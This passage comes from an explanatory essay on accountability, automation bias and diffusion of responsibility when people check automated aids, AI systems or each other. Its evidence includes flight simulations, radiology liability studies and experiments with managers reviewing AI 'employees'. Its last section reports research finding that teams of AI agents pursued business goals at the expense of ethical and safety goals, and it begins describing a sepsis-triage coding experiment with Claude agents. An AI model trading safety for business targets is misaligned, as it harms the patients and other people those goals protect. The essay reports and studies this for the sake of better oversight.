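Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review the dispute over whether to hold people accountable for how they make decisions or for the results. Supporters of process accountability think it unfair to punish people for results they cannot control, since this mostly rewards luck. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that pressure for results makes people find ways to control them, and that rules about process can become rituals that excuse failure. Experiments have mostly favoured process accountability, linking it to more thorough information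 searches and better-calibrated probability estimates.

### Who is asking

People also behave differently when they know what their judge wants to hear. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four disputed issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous. Others expected to justify them to another participant, whom the experimenters described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. Some wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and others afterwards.

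People who knew the listener's views shifted their own views towards the listener's. People who did not know the listener's views and had not yet taken a position thought about the issues in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections, which Tetlock and his colleagues call *preemptive self-criticism*. People who had already taken a position spent most of their effort justifying it, which is known as *defensive bolstering*.

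A first officer who knows that the chief pilot admires the monitoring aid might therefore follow it, while one who expects questions from an investigator whose opinion is unknown might check the gauge. A captain who has already shut down an engine might look for reasons why he was right and miss signs that the other engine was the faulty one. However, the students in this experiment were giving political opinions, which have no correct answer, whereas a gauge reading can show that a pilot is wrong whatever the chief pilot thinks.

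Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. By Wilkins's summary, they found that accountability helped most when people learned of it before deciding and did not know the audience's views. Wilkins objects that the views of real audiences, such as managers, are rarely unknown. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." For accountability to help, he thinks people must also respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

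### Why accountable people might check more

The argument that accountability makes people check an automated teammate has four premises:

1. The people using the system expect someone to judge them.
2. That person will judge them on whether they checked, or on something that checking improves.
3. They are able to check.
4. Following the machine is not their safest defence.

If all of these conditions hold, checking is the best way to prepare for awkward questions. If any one fails, accountability may change nothing or make people defer.

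### Expecting to be judged

Telling people that they are accountable may not make them feel accountable. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes two experiments with automated aids on simulated flights, one with students and one with commercial pilots. Telling the pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. Students who felt accountable for how they used the aid also checked more and made fewer errors.

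The link between feeling accountable and checking is only a correlation, and in the pilots' case the researchers looked for it after the main comparison found no effect. Conscientiousness may lead pilots both to feel accountable and to read their gauges, in which case making other pilots feel accountable might not help. Pilots may also describe themselves as accountable because they remember checking carefully. The experimenter's instruction may have had no effect because airline pilots already answer to their employers and to regulators.

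Telling people they are responsible for a decision may prompt even less checking than telling them someone will judge them. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants selected job applicants using an AI system's recommendations. Some received only general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and some learned that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors led to more checking, but the reminder of responsibility did not, which surprised the researchers.

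This does not show that accountability fails, because reminding people that they are responsible does not tell them that anyone will ask them questions. The warning may instead have worked by lowering people's estimate of how often the system was right. Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, although this too is a correlation.

Wilkins tested whether people need an authority figure in the room to feel accountable. Forty people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Wilkins told half of them that they would be interviewed afterward and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in both players' scores. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was meant to measure accountability. The behavior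 may have differed because expecting an interview made one group careful or because hearing that nobody was collecting data made the other careless. Wilkins also notes that nobody knows how long such effects last, which matters for workplaces such as airlines.

### Answering for something that checking improves

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment in favour of accountability. Students who had to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors with an automated aid. Accuracy is an outcome, so this result is somewhat at odds with the preference for process accountability. But anyone who wants to be accurate has a reason to read a gauge that will settle a question, while a pilot accountable only for speed would have a reason to skip it, because reading it takes time.

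Paying people for accuracy can have a similar effect. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice almost stopped people from withholding judgement when they did not know an answer. When the experimenters paid for accuracy, people consulted the AI less, overrode it more often, gave more correct answers and withheld judgement somewhat more. The researchers compare this with the results of Skitka and her colleagues and conclude that AI advice had changed people's willingness to use their own judgement, but not their ability. Unlike accountability, though, a bonus does not require people to explain their answers.

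Holding people accountable for accuracy might also make them override a good system too often. Patil and colleagues cite an experiment in which people accountable for their accuracy were less likely to use a rule the experimenters had taught them, because they looked for something better. If an aid is right 94% of the time, a pilot who overrides it in search of a better answer could easily do worse than one who follows it.

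Process accountability seems to avoid this problem because an organisation can require the check itself, but Patil and colleagues see a flaw in the evidence for it. In most of the experiments, people did not know which procedures their evaluators considered good, so they had to think broadly to prepare a defence. Employees usually do know, because their employer has told them. Process accountability may then lead them to conform to the approved procedure even when it is defective. If an airline requires crews to press a button marked "verified" before they carry out an instruction, crews will probably press it whether or not they have checked the instruction.

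Asking people how they reached a decision may not produce an accurate answer either. When the pilots in the flight experiment described their decisions, they tended to "remember" evidence that they had expected but that had not been present. An airline that wants to reward checking would do better to record which displays a crew opened than to rely on the crew's own account.

### Being able to check

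Accountability can make people check more often, but it can't give them evidence they don't have. Suppose it raises the share of instructions that a crew checks from 30% to 90%. If a check exposes 80% of wrong instructions, the crew catches 72% of them instead of 24%. If the gauges are so poor that a check exposes only 10%, three times as much checking raises the share caught only from 3% to 9%.

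Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 undergraduates do a simulated combat identification task, where a mistake could mean shooting a friend or missing an enemy. The students used an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time, and they also had other information to look at. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the study found no such difference among students whom the experimenters had made accountable. With only about 13 students in each of the four groups, however, it could easily have missed a real difference.

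If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had more strongly expected an inquiry, they might have been more anxious, but they would still have lacked the identification codes.

### When following the machine looks safest

Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, tested whether people use advice differently when they expect others to review the result. Participants imagined owning a house and estimated its value. Some were deciding whether to sell it (an *operating* decision), while others were reporting its value on a loan application (a *reporting* decision, which is more open to scrutiny). After making a first estimate, they saw a valuation from an estate agent or an algorithm and could revise their own.

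The researchers measured *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who first values the house at $300,000, sees advice of $340,000 and settles on $330,000 gives the advice a weight of 0.75. When participants had no information about the adviser's accuracy, they gave the algorithm more weight in the reporting decision than in the operating one. In a further experiment, people whose goal was to be objective preferred the algorithm to the human more strongly than people whose goal was to be accurate, so an algorithm seems to appeal to people who want to *look* unbiased.

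Scrutiny also made participants more critical in one respect. Learning that an adviser was highly but not perfectly accurate made them rely more on both the estate agent and the algorithm in the operating decision. In the reporting decision, it increased their reliance on the estate agent but had much less effect on their reliance on the algorithm. Accountability may therefore draw attention to a machine's faults once people know about them, even though it also makes the machine attractive as a shield against blame. However, a loan applicant also has a motive to report a high value, so scrutiny was not the only difference between the two decisions. Weight of advice also does not measure whether anyone checked the advice.

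It is less clear that following advice protects people from blame. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers judged people who had received advice to behave selfishly or generously. When somebody followed selfish advice, observers shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI, but they punished the person about equally in both cases. The study tested only selfishness, and observers may judge an honest mistake about an engine differently.

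### How blame moves the override threshold

The override rule from earlier compares the cost of following a wrong instruction, F, with the cost of overriding a right one, O. A person who expects blame adds a personal penalty to each. Let *x* be the penalty for following the system when it is wrong and *y* the penalty for overriding it when it is right. If the person also cares about the damage itself, overriding is better for that person when

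p < (F + x) / (F + x + O + y).

With F = 9 and O = 1, the threshold without blame is 0.9. Suppose that either mistake brings a penalty of 10 if the airline discovers it. The airline investigates every override, but only one in ten of the cases where a crew followed a wrong instruction, because most of those end without an accident. The expected penalties are then x = 1 and y = 10, and the threshold falls to 10/21, or about 0.48.

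If the aid is right only 60% of the time, following it causes 3.6 units of damage on average and overriding it causes 0.6. But the pilot's expected penalty, counting both damage and blame, is 0.4 × 10 = 4 for following and 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 for overriding. A pilot who understands the airline's habits will therefore follow the aid, even if she knows it is poor, and cause three more units of damage per decision on average. A pilot who cared *only* about blame would compare 1 unit for wrongly following with 10 for wrongly overriding, and would override the aid only if it were right less than 9% of the time.

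Investigating both mistakes equally would reduce the distortion but not remove it. If x and y are both 10, the threshold is 19/30, or about 0.63, because equal penalties make the two mistakes seem closer in severity than they are. The threshold stays at 0.9 only if the penalties are proportional to the damage, so a penalty of 10 for a needless override would require a penalty of 90 for wrongly following the aid.

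An airline could also drop both penalties for crews who checked properly and still got it wrong, which would return their threshold to 0.9. This is process accountability, and it works only if the airline can tell a proper check from a button press.

### What mock jurors punish

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether people blame a doctor more for overriding an AI system than for following it. Participants read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher scores meaning less risk of liability.

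Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the study with new participants in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). The table shows the average ratings by 1,356 American adults in the 2020 survey and 1,202 in the 2023 survey.

| Dose the doctor gave | What the AI had advised | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
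| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the effect of the AI's advice from the effect of departing from normal practice. In 2020, doctors scored 1.22 points lower if the AI had advised against the dose they gave, whether that dose was standard or nonstandard. The overall pattern held up in 2023, as Tacconelli and colleagues stress, but the apparent penalty for contradicting the AI was only about a third as large, at 0.42 points for either dose. People may have become less impressed by AI between the two surveys, although the surveys also worded the question differently.

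A doctor chooses a dose after seeing the advice, so the more practical comparison is between accepting and rejecting it. Rejecting standard advice lowered the rating by 1.90 points in 2020 and 0.71 in 2023. When the AI advised a nonstandard dose, rejecting it did not raise the rating, and in 2023 participants judged accepting and rejecting it about equally. Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on the medical experts they appoint. These doctors were more lenient overall, but they too rated rejecting standard advice (5.31) lower than accepting it (6.03).

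The effect was larger in a 2025 radiology experiment. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits. In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Just over 56% of the jurors sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, compared with half when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

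This looks like the penalty *y* in the formula, but whether it leads to deference depends on what the AI reports. Suppose a needless scan counts as a harm of 1, a missed bleed as 9, and a lost lawsuit as 10 for the radiologist. If the AI flags a bleed, wrongly following the flag means a needless scan and wrongly overriding it means a missed bleed, so F is 1, O is 9 and the threshold is 0.1. A 75% chance of losing a lawsuit after overriding a correct flag adds 7.5 to O, which lowers the threshold to about 0.06. The radiologist will then follow up some flags that are more than 90% likely to be false, even though the patient would be better off without the scan.

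If the AI instead reports a clear scan, wrongly following it means missing a bleed. A 50% chance of losing a lawsuit adds 5 to the penalty for that mistake, which raises the threshold for following the AI from 0.9 to about 0.93. Fear of a lawsuit therefore makes the radiologist slightly more reluctant to rely on the AI. In this example, liability encourages more testing whatever the AI reports, but encourages deference only when the AI raises an alarm. The example exaggerates the effect because it assumes that every missed bleed leads to a lawsuit.

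People who read scans seem to feel this pressure. Readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* said the legal implications made it difficult not to follow up the AI's findings. They also worried that false alarms could lead to invasive procedures with their own complications. According to *Radiologist burnout*, more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists surveyed named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

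### Getting credit for a check

Jurors can be more forgiving when they know more about the AI or the radiologist's work. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from a half to a third once they learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people often assume AI is practically infallible until they see its error rates.

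The same team then varied how the radiologist worked. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, in which 282 people acting as jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that an AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI's warning. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of the jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after a single reading, compared with 53% after two. The 53% is close to the 56% in the earlier study when no AI was used.

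This supports the idea that people can earn credit by checking. Reading the scan first also lets the radiologist form an opinion before the AI can influence it. But the second radiologist missed the bleed twice, so the patient was no better off. A hospital might adopt double reading mainly to impress juries, and a tired radiologist could treat the second reading as a formality. According to AJMC (2026), it is also unknown whether double reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the problem.

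Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, thinks radiologists still have too much reason to agree with the machine: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." This also harms patients, through extra tests and anxiety. But neither radiology experiment measured what radiologists do, and written scenarios leave out most of a trial, including the rival expert witnesses. Many claims also settle before a jury hears them, although lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

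### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where a person takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

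One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and coolant escaped. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had signaled it to close. The operators concluded that the valve was closed, and they received much of the blame. They could have paid more attention to other readings, but the designers had made the mistake easy to make.

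The subpostmasters are a clearer example, since they had to answer for a system they could hardly inspect. The Patriot officer who faced a reprimand over the F/A-18 may be another, because others had chosen the automatic mode. Nobody punished the crew that shot down the Tornado, so operators do not always end up in the crumple zone.

Many doctors expect to be blamed if they trust an AI system and it turns out to be wrong. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist imagined trusting a machine's assessment of a patient who then died by suicide, and concluded, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault." Radiologists are more divided. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when an AI system causes harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.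 An organisation that presents its AI as an employee might also shift some of the blame.

Blaming the operator raises *x*, the penalty for following a wrong system, but this can add little caution where caution is warranted and too much where it isn't. With F = 9 and O = 1, penalties of x = 10 and y = 1 raise the threshold for following the system only from 0.9 to about 0.905, because the operator already had good reason to be cautious. If the two mistakes are equally bad, with F and O both 1, the same penalties raise the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.85. The operator would then override a system that is right 80% of the time, and four out of five of those overrides would be mistakes. In both examples, the operator would still need a usable check to tell *when* the system is wrong.

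Experiments have rarely separated the threat of blame from the power to do something about it. A trial registered by Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, will try to do so. About 400 people will forecast product demand with an AI tool, and the researchers will vary whether the participant or a separate analytics team is responsible for the tool's errors. A second experiment of the same size will separately vary who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. The main measure is weight of advice, so the trial may show more about how far people follow the tool than about how carefully they check it. It is due to run until December 2027.

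## Whether sharing responsibility weakens checking

An organisation that wants more checking can add a second checker instead of putting more pressure on the one it has. Airlines put two pilots in a cockpit, hospitals have two nurses work out the same dose, and two radiologists often read the same mammogram. If one checker misses 30% of faults, and a second misses 30% of what the first missed, 9% get past both. A third checker who misses the same share of what remains would bring the figure below 3%.

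The 9% figure is right only if each person checks as carefully as they would alone. If each relaxes because the other is there, and misses 55% of faults instead of 30%, the pair misses 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, which is no better than one person checking alone.

The two people's errors must also be independent. Suppose a fifth of all faults look normal to everybody, perhaps because the display hides them, and each person misses an eighth of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, but the pair misses about 21%, because neither person catches the faults that look normal.

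Finally, whoever sees a fault has to act on it. If only the pilot can press the buttons, and the co-pilot mentions just half of the faults that he alone notices, the pair misses nearly 20% of faults.

Most research is on whether people relax. *Diffusion of responsibility* means that each member of a team feels less responsible for a task when others share it. It may lead to *social loafing*, which is working less hard in a team than alone. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes a brainstorming experiment with 140 people in 32 teams, in which diffusion of responsibility helped to explain why people loafed more in larger and more dispersed teams.

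Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, reviews the research on loafing. People pull less hard on a rope and clap more quietly when others are doing it with them. They loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner is good at the task, and when their work only duplicates somebody else's. A second checker's work nearly always duplicates the first one's. However, the presence of others can also make people work harder at simple, well-practised tasks, and some people work harder to compensate for a weak partner. The psychological research therefore isn't enough to predict what a second checker will do.

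### Two people in a simulated cockpit

Skitka tested the effect of a second checker using the same kind of simulated flight as in the experiment on automation bias. The 144 students formed 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews, and each crew flew four flights. As before, the automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

A student flying alone did everything. In the pairs, the pilot handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the map and the gauges. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. Skitka told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

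Having a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Nothing reduced errors except one form of training, which the next section covers.

Missing 1.85 events out of six is a rate of about 31%, close to the 30% in the example above. If solo crews missed 31% and the students in each pair watched independently, the pairs should have missed about 10%, or 0.6 events instead of 1.85. Results varied a lot from crew to crew, but with 48 crews of each kind, Skitka would probably have detected a difference that large. Skitka could easily have missed a benefit half that size, though, and doesn't give separate averages for pairs and solo crews. The experiment is good evidence that pairs fell short of the full benefit of independent watching, but not that they gained nothing.

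The study also can't show what went wrong. The co-pilots may have left the watching to the pilot, been distracted by the multiplication, or noticed problems and said nothing. Both students could also see the aid's messages, so the same wrong instruction could mislead them both. A companion study with professional pilots found that two-person crews made these errors too, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

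Skitka counted errors but did not measure how much each person checked. Later experiments that Cymek reviews did measure this, in a simulated chemical plant where people could check an automated system's decisions. People checked less when they worked in pairs. In one experiment, a pair's combined checks did not significantly exceed those of a person working alone. This is close to the example where each person relaxes until the second one adds nothing.

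### When a second checker does help

In those experiments, both people watched at the same time. Cymek's 2024 experiments tested people who check one after the other, as radiologists often do. Participants searched for the letter E in 320 blurred images that resembled mammograms, with the letter F as a decoy. One image in ten contained an E. They had to move a small square over an image to sharpen it, so Cymek could record how much of each image they inspected and for how long.

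Some people worked alone. Others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, though their computers were not connected. In one experiment, with 60 people, neither inspector saw the other's marks. In the other experiment, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks they thought came from the first inspector. Cymek had scripted these marks, which identified every target in the first three-quarters of the images and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked. The table shows the average number of targets people found, out of nine.

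| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Either member of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks hidden | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Marks visible (last quarter only) | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |

With the marks hidden, pairs found 71% of the targets and people working alone found 40%. Working in a pair does not seem to have made people try less hard. The two inspectors' separate scores imply that a pair with fully independent errors would have found about 73%, so their errors were nearly independent.

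When second inspectors could see the marks, they spent about 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. They were significantly faster than first inspectors, but not significantly faster than people working alone. Some of the gap between first and second inspectors may therefore come from first inspectors taking more care because they expected someone to see their work, although the difference in time between first inspectors and people working alone also fell just short of significance. Pairs still found 67% of the unmarked targets, compared with 36% for people working alone.

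Loafing was much clearer in two earlier experiments, where participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who could see a reliable partner's verdicts checked far less than people working alone. They put no extra effort into the task that was theirs alone, which might have justified checking less. Even so, these pairs found more defects than individuals did. In another experiment, people proofread a document after somebody else. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first reader was very reliable, but not if the first reader was mediocre.

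Cymek's pairs probably did so much better than Skitka's because Cymek counted a target as found if either inspector marked it, so nobody had to speak up or persuade a partner. The inspectors also had no automated aid that could mislead them both in the same way. In a cockpit, by contrast, the co-pilot has to interrupt the pilot, and both have usually read the same message.

A second checker also has drawbacks. Pairs took about twice as long in total, and in the first experiment they raised more false alarms (3.0 over the 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone). A company may decide that the extra person is not worth paying for, as Uber did when it removed the second operator from its self-driving test cars. The experiments suggest that whether a second person is worthwhile depends partly on whether the two can work separately, which is hardly possible in one car.

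### Sharing the task with a robot

Kupfer and colleagues note that diffusion of responsibility also occurs when people share tasks with automatic systems. Skitka's first experiment, which compared performance with and without the aid, offers some support. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" missed more unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). However, they answered the questions after flying, so some may have been explaining errors they already knew about.

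Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in*, tested whether people make less effort when they work with a robot. Forty-two students looked for scratches, cracks and soldering faults in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while a robot arm supposedly inspected a different set of boards. The others checked boards that the robot had supposedly already inspected and marked. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session but left out five defects in the last quarter.

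Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five defects, while those working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered nearly all of each picture, spent about the same time on it, and reported similar levels of effort and responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who worked with the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what they saw. Pilots may do something similar, since eye-tracking research has found that they can look at a display without noticing that the autopilot is in the wrong mode.

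This may not be social loafing, because neither the recorded effort nor the students' sense of responsibility fell measurably. The students may have stopped expecting to find anything new after the robot's marks had been perfect for three-quarters of a session. The study is also small, and the difference in defects found is significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes that the robot could make people worse but not better.

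Even if the loss of attention is real, the robot was well worth having. It missed 5 of the session's 96 defects, or about 5%. People checking after it missed about a third of those five, so robot and person together would miss about 1.8% of all defects. That is about double the 0.8% they would have missed if people had stayed as alert as those working alone, but far below the roughly 20% that a person missed without the robot. The robot would help less if it missed more defects, or if the ones it missed were also the hardest for people to see.

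### An AI "employee" on the organisation chart

The students' aid and the robot had no job titles, but some companies now give AI agents names and job descriptions and list them on the organisation chart. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its chart. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, recounts an interview in which a manager described an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong at the manager's company, people ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

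The researchers then tested whether the label changes how carefully managers check. About a week after the survey, they gave the managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing planted errors. Finance managers received budgets, and human-resources managers received job descriptions. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, another that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who had reported to them for six months, and a third that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee. The documents were the same in all three groups.

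Of the 1,261 managers, 857 did the review, and 813 of those passed an attention check. The accuracy tests use the 713 who also submitted marked documents.

Wiles and colleagues scored accuracy with a measure called F1, which rewards managers for catching errors and penalises them for flagging things that are correct. It combines *recall*, the share of errors that a manager caught, with *precision*, the share of the manager's flags that were real errors:

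F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A manager who catches four of ten errors and also flags two correct passages has a recall of 0.4, a precision of about 0.67 and an F1 of 0.5.

Across all managers, labelling the AI an employee instead of a tool changed F1 by only 0.004, from 0.48 with the tool label. But among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisation charts, the employee label lowered F1 by 0.069 from 0.44, a fall of about 16%. The share of these managers who requested an additional reviewer rose from 50% to 72%. They also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. Calling the drafter a *human* employee produced no similar fall in accuracy, so the word "employee" does not explain the result by itself.

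### What the subgroup can and cannot show

The researchers assigned the labels at random, so within this subgroup the comparison between "tool" and "employee" is a proper experiment. But they couldn't assign managers at random to companies with or without AI on the chart. Companies with AI agents on the chart tend to be larger and are more often in technology or finance. Their managers are more junior on average and use AI more. Any of these differences, or an unmeasured one, might explain why the label mattered only in those companies.

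Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, company size or working in the technology industry produced the same pattern. None did. This makes the chart a more plausible explanation, but it doesn't show that adding an AI agent to a company's chart would make its managers less careful.

The subgroup is also small. If it made up the same 23% of the accuracy sample, it had about 164 managers, or roughly 55 for each label. The contrast with other companies is statistically stronger for the extra reviews than for accuracy, and it is weak for accountability, reaching only the 10% significance level. A replication that recruited mainly from companies with AI on the chart would be more useful than further analysis of these data.

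Two summaries from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), where three of the paper's four authors work, omit the subgroup. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* reports that a study of more than 1,200 managers found that they identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee. *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) repeats the 18% figure. More than 1,200 is the number of managers surveyed, not the number who reviewed documents.

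The 18% is probably a subgroup result as well. The accountability figures that BCG reports beside it, 9 and 8 points, match the subgroup's and not the full sample's. In the subgroup, recall (the share of errors caught) fell by about 7 points from 37%, a relative drop of roughly 19%. So BCG's figure seems to describe recall, while the paper's 16% describes F1, which also counts false alarms. A reader of BCG's summaries would easily conclude that the label makes managers in general less careful, but the paper found no such effect.

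Kropp, Bedard and colleagues also write that their randomised experiment found that humanising AI can erode professional identity and trust. But the paper's evidence on identity and trust comes from correlations in the survey. In the experiment, the label had no clear effect on managers' worries about their jobs or their wish to adopt AI.

### Whether the extra reviews make up for it

Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that asking a colleague to review the AI employee's work amounts to "people sort of passing the buck". His reading is a natural one because these managers caught fewer errors themselves and then asked someone else to look.

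The way the researchers measured requests makes this less clear-cut. Nearly everyone wanted another review when it was free. For the 50% and 72% figures, managers had to bet on their own performance. They gained three tickets for requesting a review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more. Average recall in the subgroup was 37% or less, so most of its managers should have asked. Those with the AI-employee label made the right choice more often. They may have checked less carefully and known it, which is better than signing off with confidence after a less careful check.

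Extra reviews could make up for the lost accuracy. With the tool label, managers in the subgroup caught 37% of errors, and half of them requested a second reviewer. With the employee label, they caught 30%, and 72% requested one. Suppose the second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors under either label. The total caught would then be about 49% in both cases, but the employee label would require 22 more reviews for every 100 managers.

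The calculation assumes, as at the start of this section, that the second reviewer is as careful as somebody working alone and that the reviewer's errors are independent of the manager's. In some of the experiments above, however, people took less care when a reliable partner had gone first. No second reviewer took part in the experiment, so nobody knows whether the errors would be independent.

### Who takes the blame in a human-AI team

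Four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), with 1,801 participants in total, seem to contradict the idea that people shift responsibility onto an AI colleague. Participants read about a two-member team, either two people or a person and an AI system, that processed bank loans. An investigation then found that the team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, but participants were not told which member was at fault. They divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 (all on the other member) to 100 (all on the human in question).

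Participants put more responsibility on a human who worked with an AI than on one who worked with another human, by 7 to 14 points depending on the study. They did so even when they imagined themselves in the team. In one study, they gave themselves 59 points when their partner was an AI and 48 when it was human, although people often try to avoid blame and the AI would have been easy to blame.

Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less autonomous, meaning less free to choose what it does. In the study that measured perceived autonomy, it accounted for a little under half of the effect. People's views of how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the effect. The researchers had not registered the studies in advance, and all four concern bank loans.

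Participants assigned some blame to the AI. Other researchers have also found that people hold machines responsible, though many philosophers think this makes little sense. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany in which people, on average, blamed a human-robot team about as much as a team of two humans. Including a machine seems to change how people divide the blame more than it changes the total.

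The results of Wiles and of Nyilasy can both be right, partly because they compare different things. Wiles and colleagues mainly compare an AI called an employee with an AI called a tool, while Nyilasy and colleagues compare an AI partner with a human one. Wiles and colleagues' data also allow a comparison between AI and human employees. At companies without AI on the chart, managers assigned themselves about 4 points more responsibility when the drafter was an AI employee than when it was a human employee. This difference is not significant, but it is in the direction Nyilasy and colleagues found. At companies with AI on the chart, managers assigned themselves about 6 points less responsibility for an AI employee's draft than for a human employee's.

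Perceived autonomy might explain why the two kinds of company differ. An AI with a job title, a manager and a place on the org chart may seem to have authority, and therefore some responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect could reverse when an AI has broad delegated authority. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* also fits this explanation, since participants blamed human-like artificial teammates more when those teammates had a higher rank. But no experiment has varied an AI's authority and measured both blame and checking.

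The two sets of experiments also concern different moments. Wiles and colleagues' managers were reviewing drafts before anything had gone wrong, while Nyilasy and colleagues' participants already knew that people had been harmed. A loan officer could skim an AI's recommendation because the AI seems to have dealt with the application, and still feel responsible when the bank later discovers that the recommendation was discriminatory, but that would be too late to protect the applicant.

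Even in Wiles and colleagues' subgroup, managers who reviewed the AI employee's work assigned themselves about 42% of the accountability and the AI about 27%. People can therefore keep the largest share of the responsibility and still check less, so a company can't tell whether staff looked at a document by asking them who is responsible for it.

### Diffusion among AI agents

Companies also build teams made up entirely of AI agents. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared such teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the teams were better at achieving business goals but worse at keeping to ethical and safety goals. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause through experiments on agents built on Anthropic's Claude models, not on people.

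In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because catching 95% of cases would cost at least about $1,400 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

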